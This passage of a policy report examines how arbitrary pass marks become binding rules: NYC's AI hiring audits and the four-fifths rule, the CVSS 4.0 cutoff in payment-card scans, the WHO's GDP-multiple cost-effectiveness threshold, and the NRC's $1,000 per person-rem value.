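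In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI audits hiring algorithms and would gain from stricter enforcement. More enforcement should produce more published ratios, but it would not establish which ratios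 are acceptable.

### The case for a simple screen

The four-fifths rule is easy to defend as a way to decide where to look first. It requires only four numbers, so a job applicant or an official with no statistical training can apply it. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and cannot analyze each one as fully as a court would, so an imperfect screen may find more discrimination than a better test that nobody has time to run.

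Wright and colleagues suggest that a law like New York's could set a minimum ratio, even one that is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". They reason that an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and New York offers no protection in return. Not publishing may cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case can cost much more. With a legal minimum, and some protection for employers that meet it, publishing would be less risky.

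A minimum would also increase the incentive to choose convenient data, which the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues already considered easy to do. The proposal therefore depends on rules about sampling and missing data that the city has not written. An agency that uses 0.8 to choose its investigations can later discover that a gap was due to chance, but when a software package marks a tool as passing at 0.8, there is no later step in which anyone would discover that the result was wrong.

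### The Guidelines and federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government is withdrawing support from the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's current reading of the disparate-impact provisions is unconstitutional. It named the Guidelines as part of that reading.

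Former EEOC leaders dispute the opinion, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the provisions as enforceable and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises their reply. The rescinded guidance concerns affirmative action and is separate from the Uniform Guidelines.

The Uniform Guidelines appear to still be in place, but the EEOC has submitted a proposal to rescind them for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. As of early December, the EEOC does not seem to have published a final rescission. According to the agenda, the action would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. One of those agencies,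 the Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July.

Disparate-impact law would survive rescission, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and workers can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, and Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) reports similar advice from experts. States are also adding their own requirements. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe an Illinois law, in force since January, that prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. Employers thus have reasons to keep calculating impact ratios, and their software and consultants already use 0.8 as the threshold.

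The rules for New York City's law take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC every year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending that requirement. If the EEOC drops the form, the city may have to write the categories into its own rules. It would not need to change the rules for the 0.8 threshold, because they don't mention it.

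## The 4.0 vulnerability score in payment-card security contracts

The payment-card industry's security standard has included a pass mark since 2007, whereas New York City's hiring law leaves auditors to find their own. A business that takes card payments fails its quarterly external scan if an internet-facing system has a flaw that scores 4.0 or more out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists designed to describe how severe a software flaw is. Until 2026, the US government used the same scale to set repair deadlines for its agencies.

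### How the base score works

CVSS dates from 2004 and belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit. In version 3.1, the first choice for card scans, analysts score a flaw by answering eight questions about it. Four concern the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what kind of account it needs, and whether a user has to do something such as open a file. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stay unaltered) and availability. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw.

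Each answer stands for a fixed decimal. If the damage does not spread, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A are the three losses, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. V, X, P and U are the four answers about the attack, and their values are higher for easier attacks. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

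Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw, without an account or a user's help, to learn a little confidential information. Exploitability is 3.89 and impact is 1.41, so the score is 5.3, which fails the card industry's 4.0 threshold. If the attack also needs conditions outside the attacker's control, the attack-complexity value drops from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score falls to 3.7, which passes.

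The CVSS version 3.1 *User Guide* warns that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The score leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the affected system does for its owner. Organisations can adjust the score for both, but that takes information an outside scanner rarely has. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the version 4 base score uses worst-case values for both until someone supplies better ones.

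### Where the severity bands came from

A CVSS score can take 101 values, from 0.0 to 10.0, but most people use severity bands instead. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the bands for three versions of CVSS. For version 2, the NVD supplied the labels itself: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0 and high from 7.0. The specifications for versions 3 and 4 define the bands themselves, keeping the boundaries at 4.0 and 7.0 and adding a critical band from 9.0.

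No one seems to have published an argument for ending the low band at 3.9 instead of 3.4 or 4.4. The only reason may be that the two original boundaries divide a ten-point scale into rough thirds.

The formulas have changed much more than the boundaries. According to a history of version 2 by CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the system, statisticians helped rework the calculation because scores tended to cluster in a few places. For version 3, the group sorted sample combinations of answers into bands, then tuned the formula until the scores fitted those bands to within half a point. A combination that the group regarded as low could therefore score 4.4.

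Version 4 dropped the formula. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, FIRST's official specification, describes how experts compared sets of flaws and ranked them from least to most severe. They then decided where in the ranking each band should start, aiming to match version 3, and distributed each band's scores among the flaws in it. A score of 4.0 is therefore the label for the bottom of the medium band, not a measured level of severity. The group has twice fitted new scores around it.

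### How a band boundary became a contract term

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require banks to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and the banks put it into their contracts with merchants. For most merchants, compliance is therefore a contractual duty rather than a legal one. According to the *User Guide*, the standard adopted CVSS version 2 in September 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The industry probably took the figure from the database's boundary between low and medium. *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Young's slide presentation for the standard's council, gives the rule as fixing everything "above CVSS 3.9", meaning every flaw above the low band.

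WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed* reproduces the current requirement for an external scan at least every three months by a vendor the council has approved. The standard lets companies meet many requirements by a method of their own, called the customized approach, but not this one, so a merchant can't replace a passing scan with another way of protecting its website. A provider in the EU, by contrast, can argue that its model is an exception to the 10^25 presumption. Merchants must also scan after a significant change to a system and resolve flaws scored 4.0 or higher, but for that scan WithPCI also shows an objective that a company may meet in its own way.

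The rule now also covers more businesses. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) explains that version 4 of the standard made external scans compulsory for a class of small merchants that outsource the handling of card data. The council's reason was that criminals were breaching such merchants "at alarming rates". That is a good reason to scan them, but not a reason to set the failing score at 4.0 rather than 5.0.

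The version of CVSS that a scanner uses can decide whether a system passes. *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, documentation from the scanning company Praetorian, gives the order the council prescribes: the database's version 3.1 score if there is one, then version 3.0, then version 2, and finally a 3.1 score that the vendor calculates. POODLE, a flaw in an old encryption protocol that researchers disclosed in 2014, scores 4.3 under version 2 and 3.4 under version 3.1. The change of version turned a failing score into a passing one, though the flaw and the pass mark stayed the same. A scanner might still fail the system on other grounds.

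### A flaw at 3.9 and a flaw at 4.0

A shop's web server might have a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with an administrator's account, some action by a user and conditions the attacker can't control. The attacker could then read some data, alter some and partly disrupt the service. The flaw's exploitability is 0.51 and its impact is 3.37, so its score is 3.9.

An attacker can exploit the second flaw without an account or any action by a user. The flaw leaks a little information from a component other than the one that contains it. When damage spreads to another component, the formula uses a different impact calculation and multiplies the total by 1.08. The score is therefore 1.08 × (1.44 + 2.22), or 3.95, which rounds up to 4.0. If the analyst had decided that the leaked information belonged to the flawed component, the score would have been 3.7.

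The first flaw doesn't stop the shop from passing its scan. The shop should still deal with it, but can decide how urgent it is. The second makes the shop fail the scan even if the scanner finds nothing else, and the shop has to fix it and scan again. A merchant generally needs passing scans for each of the previous four quarters, according to the council's FAQ (PCI SSC), though a merchant facing its first assessment may need fewer.

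If the same two flaws were on an internal system, the shop would rank them by its own assessment of risk. The consultancy Tevora notes in *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning* that CVSS is optional for internal systems.

The pass mark is easier to defend than this comparison suggests. Scanning vendors check large numbers of merchants they know little about, and many of those merchants have no security staff who could argue for leaving a flaw alone. A fixed mark makes that argument unnecessary, and repairing a 4.0 flaw may take no more than an update. The council also doesn't rely on the score alone, since default passwords and software its maker no longer supports fail a scan whatever the score, according to Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*. The main drawback is that some merchants must spend time on a harmless 4.0 flaw while something more dangerous goes unfixed.

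### Criticism of the formula

Some of the sharpest critics of CVSS helped to build it. Art Manion worked on vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center and belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. One slide in Manion (2017), *Desperately Seeking Severity*, begins "I feel bad criticizing". Four years later he co-wrote the best-known critique, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), *Time to Change the CVSS?*, which objected that nobody had published a justification for the formula. For example, the formula turns the ranks "low" and "high" into 0.22 and 0.56, which implies that a high loss is about two and a half times as bad as a low one.

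Jonathan Spring then helped test the formula, and Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) found that the version 3 equation closely, though not perfectly, captures the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. This answers part of the objection, since the constants are at least a fair summary of those experts' views, but it does not show that the flaws they consider severe do more damage.

The score also depends on who does the rating. When the database has no score for a flaw, the scanning vendor assigns one, so two vendors could reach different verdicts on the same server. Even a small disagreement could be enough. In the example above, the scores of 3.7 and 4.0 differed only because of a judgement about which component the leaked information belonged to.

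*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes further, reporting in its abstract "no correlation" between scores and the flaws that attackers exploit. Counts by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) support the more modest conclusion that most flaws rated high or critical are never attacked, or that any attacks go unnoticed. In its slides *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, CISA counted 56,342 flaws rated high or critical in July 2022 and 787 on its list of flaws known to be exploited, a ratio of about 72 to one. But the counts don't give the rate of exploitation for low-rated flaws, which could be lower still, so there may be some correlation.

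### Federal repair deadlines from 2019 to 2026

CISA had itself built rules on the bands. Its *BOD 19-02*, a binding directive from April 2019, gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to repair high ones, from the day a scan first detected them. Medium flaws had no deadline. The card industry and the government thus used the same scale and bands but set their thresholds three points apart, at 4.0 and 7.0 respectively.

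| Base score (version 3) | Band | Card industry's external scan | Federal deadline under the 2019 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | Low | Passes | None |
| 4.0 | Medium | Fails | None |
| 7.0 | High | Fails | 30 days |
| 9.0 | Critical | Fails | 15 days |

Kovacs (2019) reported that CISA at first classified flaws by version 2, which has no critical band. In June 2022 it switched to version 3 scores where they existed. For flaws without one, it kept using version 2 and counted only a 10.0 as critical. A score of 9.5 therefore meant a 15-day deadline under version 3 but a 30-day deadline under version 2. The two deadlines in the directive's text did not change.

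By then CISA was telling agencies that the base score alone was "insufficient" for deciding what to fix first. Its alternative was the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which it had created in November 2021 through *BOD 22-01*. Agencies had two weeks to repair a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA explained that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws, often combining several with modest scores to get deeper into a network. Of the flaws they used, they attacked 42 per cent on the day of disclosure and 75 per cent within 28 days. A one-month deadline for "high" flaws was therefore too long for the few that attackers used, and shorter than necessary for most of the rest.

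A catalog of past attacks lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, is meant to fill that gap by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. That probability is closer to what a defender wants to know than a severity score is, but anyone who wants a pass mark still has to choose one, and they might choose 10 per cent simply because it is a round number, like 4.0.

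The 2021 directive supplemented the 2019 one, so agencies followed both for more than four years. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, replaced them. It uses four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. A guide from the security company Tenable, *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), sorts the 16 possible combinations into five tiers.

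| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the catalog, total control | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Certain other severe cases, such as an exposed system with an automatable flaw that gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws in the catalog, and several riskier combinations outside it | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations | 60 days |
| None of the four risk factors | Next system upgrade |

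The federal deadline does not depend on CVSS scores. If the shop's two flaws were on a federal server, they would have the same deadline, provided that neither was in the catalog and an attacker could not automate an attack on either.

The critics at Carnegie Mellon had some influence on the change. The four questions come from SSVC, a decision method that Spring, Manion and their co-authors had proposed as an alternative to scoring. Spring is now an adviser at CISA, and CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that he co-wrote the agency's public explanation of the directive. In September, CISA (2026) also ended a weekly bulletin that summarised new flaws by their CVSS scores.

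Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so it is too early to judge the results. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and about 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that agencies could meet them. He has some grounds for doubt, since organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

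### New deadlines, and scores for AI

The directive has replaced one set of numbers with another. CISA asked some agencies beforehand whether a three-day deadline was feasible, and the 14-day deadline matches the two weeks in the 2021 directive. Neither figure seems to come from a calculation of how much harm each extra day of delay causes. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that CISA has committed to regular reviews based on the results.

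If the deadlines are written into contracts, those reviews may not cover them. CISA told agencies to check whether their contracts need changing, and the law firm Wiley warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that people may mistake the timetable for one that every organisation should follow. Tenable, which sells tools for this work, expects the new framework to become a de facto standard across industries. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud companies serving the government, brought forward its own matching rules to 7 December and will revoke the certification of companies that still do not follow them after 7 March 2027.

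The card industry's cutoff remains 4.0. Praetorian's list of accepted scores does not include CVSS version 4. Adopting version 4 would not require a new cutoff, because its medium band also starts at 4.0. Federal agencies no longer have to consider the score, but a merchant can still fail its quarterly scan because of it.

It is less clear whether scoring schemes for AI vulnerabilities will keep the bands. An early version of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, from the security non-profit OWASP, starts with a CVSS base score, adds an assessment of traits such as an AI agent's autonomy, and reports the result on the same scale of 0 to 10. That makes 4.0 easy to carry over into a contract for AI services. But a flaw with a base score of 3.7 might then fail because the agent containing it can act without supervision. That may be a sensible reason to fail it, but nobody considered it when the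 card industry adopted 4.0 in 2007.

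## The WHO's one-to-three-times-GDP rule for judging health spending

In 2016, staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) publicly warned against a threshold that the WHO itself had made popular. Under this rule, a treatment or health programme is "cost-effective" if it buys a year of healthy life for less than three times a country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per head, and "very cost-effective" if it does so for less than one times GDP per head. The rule was already standard in studies of poorer countries by then, so the years since show how much an author can do to take back a number.

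### What a DALY costs

Health economists measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Someone who dies ten years early loses ten DALYs, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses two. A programme that prevents such losses "averts" DALYs, and its price is the extra cost divided by the extra health:

cost per DALY averted = (cost of the programme − cost of current care) ÷ additional DALYs averted

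If a vaccination campaign costs $100,000 more than current care and averts 50 more DALYs, the ratio is $2,000 per DALY averted. Some studies instead count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure healthy years gained.

The ratio doesn't tell a health ministry whether the price is too high. According to *Use and Misuse of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Thresholds in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Leech, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the World Bank in 1993 called a programme highly cost-effective if averting a DALY cost less than $50 in a low-income country or $150 in a middle-income one. WHO's later limits were much higher. In a country with GDP per head of $2,000, they are $2,000 and $6,000.

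### From an illustration to a rule

The multiples go back to a report by the WHO's Commission on Macroeconomics and Health (Sachs, 2001). The commission wanted governments and donors to spend more on health, so it tried to show how much disease costs a society. It wrote that, by "some estimates", a year of healthy life is worth about three times a person's annual earnings, because people also value leisure, a longer life and freedom from pain.

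The commission then used malaria as an example. Sub-Saharan Africa had lost 36 million DALYs to the disease in 1999, when its population was 616 million. If a DALY is worth one year's average income, the loss was 36 ÷ 616, or 5.8 per cent of the region's annual income. At three times average income, it was 17.4 per cent. The same calculation for AIDS gave 11.7 and 35.1 per cent. The commission called the results rough estimates and introduced them with the words "let us illustrate".

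One and three were therefore a low and a high value for the harm a disease does. The passage sets no limit on what a ministry should pay to prevent that harm. WHO's cost-effectiveness programme, WHO-CHOICE, turned the two values into limits in the next two years. Leech and colleagues write that the commission never meant to endorse a threshold. *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2016), written by WHO staff, says the commission did suggest one, on the reasoning that it is sensible to pay up to what a healthy year is worth.

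That reasoning works for a family that values a healthy year at $6,000 and can buy one for $5,500 by giving up other purchases. A ministry with a fixed budget has to take the $5,500 from other patients' care, so its decision should depend on how much health those patients lose.

### A $5,500 treatment

Suppose the ministry in the country with GDP per head of $2,000 can buy a new drug that averts a DALY for $5,500. The drug passes because this is below the $6,000 threshold. Spending $5.5 million on it would avert 1,000 DALYs. But if the ministry's clinics could avert a DALY for $1,000 by treating more people, the same money would avert 5,500 DALYs there. Taking the money from the clinics to pay for the drug would leave the population 4,500 DALYs worse off.

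The rule sets its threshold as a multiple, like the fourfold testing trigger in Anthropic's first safety policy. If GDP per head doubled, the threshold would double too, and a drug costing $11,000 per DALY would pass even if the health budget had not grown.

*Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* (Marseille, Larson and colleagues, 2014) describes a case from Zambia, where GDP per head was about 1,684 international dollars (I$, a unit that adjusts for differences in local prices).

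| Programme | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted for I$1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria | I$29 | 34,483 |
| Screening and treatment for syphilis in pregnancy | up to I$127 | 7,859 |
| Drug treatment for HIV | I$963 | 1,038 |

All three programmes count as very cost-effective, though a million dollars spent on bednets averts 33 times as many DALYs as the same sum spent on HIV drugs. Zambia may still have reason to treat HIV, because more money for nets buys little once every household has them, and a ministry may have reasons of fairness to treat people who would otherwise die. But the label doesn't help an official choose between the programmes, because it applies to all of them.

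Marseille and colleagues also argue that the rule excludes almost nothing that works. They estimate that a clean-water programme in Kenya costing I$37 a year per household would avert a DALY for about I$600 if it cut deaths from diarrhoea by a fifth. The rule's upper limit for Kenya was I$5,211. The programme would still pass at twice the cost or with a quarter of the effect, and even a large trial probably could not detect an effect that small. So any programme with a benefit that a trial can detect will count as cost-effective.

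The rule does not take account of the total cost of a treatment. A drug that added a year to everyone's life, at a cost per person of one year's GDP per head, would be right at the limit for "very cost-effective", but giving it to the whole population would use up the country's entire GDP for a year.

They preferred a league table to a stricter multiple, since half of GDP per head would be as arbitrary as three times. In a league table, a ministry ranks programmes by cost per DALY and pays for them from the top until the money runs out. The cost per DALY of the last programme it can afford is its actual limit. In one such table for HIV in Africa, the first step is a mass-media campaign at I$3 per DALY and the last is second-line drugs at I$5,175. Many poor countries, however, have no cost estimates of their own and would have to use their neighbours'.

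### How the rule spread

Leech and colleagues examined 381 studies of low- and middle-income countries, published from 2000 to 2015, that reported a cost per DALY. Of these, 250 (66 per cent) used WHO's multiples and no other threshold, and another 23 per cent named no threshold. The share using WHO's rule rose from 10 per cent in 2000–2002 to 76 per cent in 2013–2015. The early figure comes from very few studies (only four appeared in 2000), but that can't explain so steep a rise.

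They then picked 60 of the 250 papers at random and read them in full. None of the 60 explained why the multiples suited the country in question; each only cited the commission, WHO or other papers. Marseille and colleagues suggest that this was enough because a global threshold saves researchers the work of comparing their result with local alternatives and reassures journal editors that a study meets international norms.

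Rich countries mostly did not use the WHO's rule. *Comparison of Economic Evaluation Methods Across Low‐income, Middle‐income and High‐income Countries* found that, among studies that named a threshold, 87 to 88 per cent of those from poorer countries used the WHO's, compared with 8 per cent of those from high-income countries.

At least one government went further than the researchers. In 2012, Poland made three times GDP per head the legal limit on the cost per QALY of new medicines the state would pay for.

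### What the WHO staff said in 2016

Bertram and six colleagues at WHO answered the critics in September 2016. They wrote that a fixed threshold "should never be used as a stand-alone criterion for decision-making". They objected in particular to using three times GDP per head to approve funding or set the price of a drug, and said that WHO-CHOICE had never recommended this. They described the figures as "generic global norms" and said WHO had always assumed that countries would also consider what they could afford and carry out.

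Their best example is from Peru. An analysis there found that adding trastuzumab, a breast-cancer drug, would cost less than three times GDP per head for each DALY averted. But the total cost would have been more than the country's entire budget for treating breast cancer. They also warned that a rigid limit gives drug companies a reason to adjust their estimates until their product meets it.

The claim that WHO never intended a decision rule is hard to reconcile with the WHO-CHOICE wording that Bertram and colleagues themselves quote, which sorts every programme into very cost-effective, cost-effective or "not cost–effective". Those categories are verdicts, and a reader could reasonably act on them.

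The statement was also only a partial withdrawal. Bertram and colleagues objected to how people used the multiples but still regarded them as a sign of good or poor value. Instead of a number, they recommended a process that used local evidence, had legal backing and gave patients a say. That is sound advice for a ministry with the staff to follow it, but it was little use to a researcher who needed a one-sentence conclusion for a paper.

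### Estimates of what health systems give up

By then economists had begun to estimate the figure that a fixed budget calls for, namely how much a health system has to spend at the margin to produce one more year of healthy life. For England, an earlier study had put it at £12,936 per QALY. Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016), in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, extended that result to other countries by assuming that the figure varies with income in the same way as the sums people will pay to reduce their risk of death. In its simplest form the calculation is:

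threshold = $18,609 × (country's GDP per head ÷ $36,197)^e

The first number is the English estimate in price-adjusted dollars and the second is British GDP per head. The exponent e measures how strongly the threshold responds to income, and Woods and colleagues mostly tried values from 1 to 2. If the $2,000 in the example is also price-adjusted, the threshold is about $1,030 when e is 1 and about $57 when e is 2. The new drug costs $5,500 per DALY, more than five times the higher threshold.

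The method gives 1 to 51 per cent of GDP per head for Malawi, 14 to 51 per cent for Indonesia and about 33 to 59 per cent for Kazakhstan. The 51 per cent recurs because the formula gives every country the British ratio when e is 1. The estimates depend on one country's data and a guess about e, and Woods and colleagues call them a first attempt. They couldn't say whether the errors were more likely to make the estimates too high or too low.

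A different method reached similar results. Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the efficiency path to universal health coverage*, started from the growth of health spending and life expectancy:

threshold per life-year = (proportional growth in spending ÷ years of life expectancy gained) × spending per head × life expectancy

In their example, a country's spending grows by 16 per cent, to $639 per head, while life expectancy rises by one year. If the country wants to continue on that path to a life expectancy of 77, it should pay on average no more than 0.16 × 639 × 77, or about $7,870, for a year of life. The resulting threshold per QALY was below GDP per head in 97 per cent of 174 countries, and below half of GDP per head in 96 per cent of low-income countries.

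A serious weakness of the method is that its ratio can't isolate what health spending achieves, because life expectancy also changes with schooling, epidemics and recessions. Vallejo-Torres, Claxton and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Challenges of calculating cost-effectiveness thresholds* and doubt that the figures measure what patients lose when money is moved elsewhere. Claxton had worked on both the English estimate and its extension to other countries, so this is partly a dispute between rival methods. In *Updated Cost-Effectiveness Threshold Estimates For 174 Countries*, Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues (2025) have since added forecasts of economic growth, which raised the figure for India, but most thresholds stayed below GDP per head. Neither side supports a threshold of three times GDP per head for a poor country.

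### Use of the rule after the statement

*The Use of Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds for Evaluating Health Interventions* (Kazibwe, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of later use. It reviewed 230 studies of low- and middle-income countries published between January 2015 and January 2020, and found that 84.3 per cent used a threshold of one to three times GDP per head. About a third of those chose the top of the range. Only three of the 230 studies used a threshold that reflected what the health system would give up, and none used a locally developed threshold. A study of Thailand applied three times GDP per head even though the country had set a lower limit of its own.

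This period began some 20 months before the WHO staff's statement, and Kazibwe and colleagues do not break the result down by year. The figures still rule out a large fall in the rule's use. Even if every study published before the statement used the rule, about 76 per cent of the later ones must have used it too, assuming studies appeared at an even pace. Leech and colleagues found the same share for 2013–2015. Some of the later papers had already been submitted to journals when the statement came out, so the figures show only that use of the rule did not visibly decline in the first few years.

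Kazibwe and colleagues also report that 90 per cent of programmes judged by the GDP rule came out as cost-effective, against 29 per cent of the rest. These figures overstate the difference, because most of the rest received no verdict. Of the 41 that did, 33 (80 per cent) were judged cost-effective.

No comparable count seems to exist for the years since 2020, and the signs are mixed. *Why cost-effectiveness thresholds for global health donors differ* (2023) describes a shift in best practice away from the multiples. *Cost-effectiveness of intrapartum azithromycin to prevent maternal infection, sepsis, or death*, a recent trial analysis, cites Kazibwe and colleagues' criticism in choosing its thresholds. But China's official 2020 guidelines adopted limits of one and three times GDP per head four years after the statement. *Cost-effectiveness of semaglutide versus dulaglutide for Type 2 Diabetes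 in China* follows them with a limit of ¥268,074, three times GDP per head.

Another recent study, *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin for youth*, calls the WHO threshold "still widely used" and says that no single alternative has replaced it. For Tanzania, it gives a limit of $3,674 at three times GDP per head and $453 on Woods and colleagues' estimate, so a treatment costing $2,000 per DALY would pass under the first limit and fail under the second. The study also says that WHO proposed the rule in 2001, the year of the commission's illustration.

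WHO changed its own practice only in part. Its list of recommended measures against chronic disease had relied partly on the GDP multiples. WHO (2022) instead describes "best buys" as measures that cost no more than I$100 per DALY in low- and middle-income countries. But Kazibwe and colleagues found that WHO-CHOICE still used the multiples. WHO staff could not amend Polish law or stop Chinese officials from adopting the multiples, and their statement was less likely to persuade anyone while the programme that had introduced the multiples was still using them.

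The United States has a parallel in the threshold of $50,000 per QALY, which came from an estimate for kidney dialysis. Neumann and Kim (2023) write in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used by study authors, 1990-2021* that it had little theoretical or empirical justification. Among studies that name a threshold, the share using $50,000 has fallen from 43.6 per cent in the 1990s to 13.8 per cent, while the share using $150,000 has risen from zero to 25.9 per cent, according to Healthcare Economist's *How have US cost-effectiveness thresholds changed over time?* (2023).

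American researchers could switch to another round number. *What next after GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds?* argues that discouraging the WHO rule left officials in poorer countries with a "vacuum", and suggests five ways to fill it, including methods for developing a local threshold. Kazibwe and colleagues suggest a quicker substitute, half of GDP per head, which they consider just as easy to use. This is much closer to the evidence than three times GDP per head, but it is an average of uncertain estimates. For the poorest countries, Woods and colleagues' range goes as low as 1 per cent of GDP per head, so a ministry that always used one half could still pay far too much.

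## Two numbers that were labelled provisional: nuclear dose costs and arsenic in water

The commission behind the GDP multiples called its results rough but never marked the multiples as temporary. An obvious precaution is to label a number "interim" or "provisional". American nuclear regulators did this in 1975 with a price for radiation dose, and the WHO did it in 1993 with a limit on arsenic in drinking water.

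### The price of a person-rem

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is a unit for the total dose across a population. If a nuclear plant gives each of 100,000 people a dose of a hundred-thousandth of a rem, the collective dose is one person-rem.

Nuclear plants release small amounts of radioactive material in normal operation. Extra filters and tanks reduce the releases, but deciding when another filter is no longer worth its cost requires a dollar value for a person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. That question came up at a federal hearing in 1974. According to NRC (1995), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of its own policy, studies published before the hearing gave values from $10 to $980. The Commission found "no consensus" on the right one and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure.

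The interim value of $1,000 was higher than all of the studies' estimates, the highest of which was $980. The Commission may have wanted to err on the side of safety, and it may also have wanted a round number.

The figure went into Appendix I to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. CustomsMobile's *Appendix I to Part 50* reproduces the wording, under which applicants "shall" use $1,000 "As an interim measure and until establishment and adoption of better values". The value applies to doses to the whole body and separately to doses to the thyroid. Like the stopgap in Executive Order 14110, it was both temporary and binding. Applicants may use a lower value if they can show that it suits their case, but the paragraph has no matching provision for a higher one.

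An applicant for a reactor licence has to add proven equipment to its waste system, starting with the best value for money, for as long as the benefit to people within 50 miles justifies the cost. Suppose the next filter would cost $15,000 a year and avert 4 person-rem a year:

benefit = 4 × $1,000 = $4,000 a year

The applicant can leave the filter out. At $5,200 per person-rem, the value the NRC now uses for most other purposes, the benefit would be $20,800, and the applicant would have to install the filter.

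### From waste filters to reactor accidents

NRC staff soon used the interim value for much more than the routine releases it was meant for. Guidelines from 1977 recommended using it, "or other agreed upon value", to judge proposed safety rules in general. In 1982 the staff began using it to rank unresolved safety problems. A 1983 handbook told analysts to try a range of values that included $1,000, and applying the handbook became standard practice.

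The caveats survived in some of these documents but had little visible effect on the calculations. In 1985 analysts tested 80 possible improvements to a General Electric reactor design against $1,000 per person-rem. After a court ruling in 1989, the staff used the same figure to screen improvements at the Limerick and Comanche Peak plants and concluded that neither plant needed a design change.

The meaning of the number also changed. Until 1985 it covered only harm to health. That year the staff decided it would also cover damage to property outside the plant, but left it at $1,000. If the figure had measured the harm from a person-rem, it should have gone up when the staff added another kind of harm.

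In 1983 the Commission adopted a policy on safety goals for a two-year trial. The policy included the $1,000 per person-rem figure and provided for adjusting it for inflation. Commenters proposed values from about $100 to more than $1,000, and the Commission left the figure out of the final policy in 1986. But the staff kept using $1,000 in their analyses, without adjusting it for inflation.

### Inflation and the revisions of 1995 and 2022

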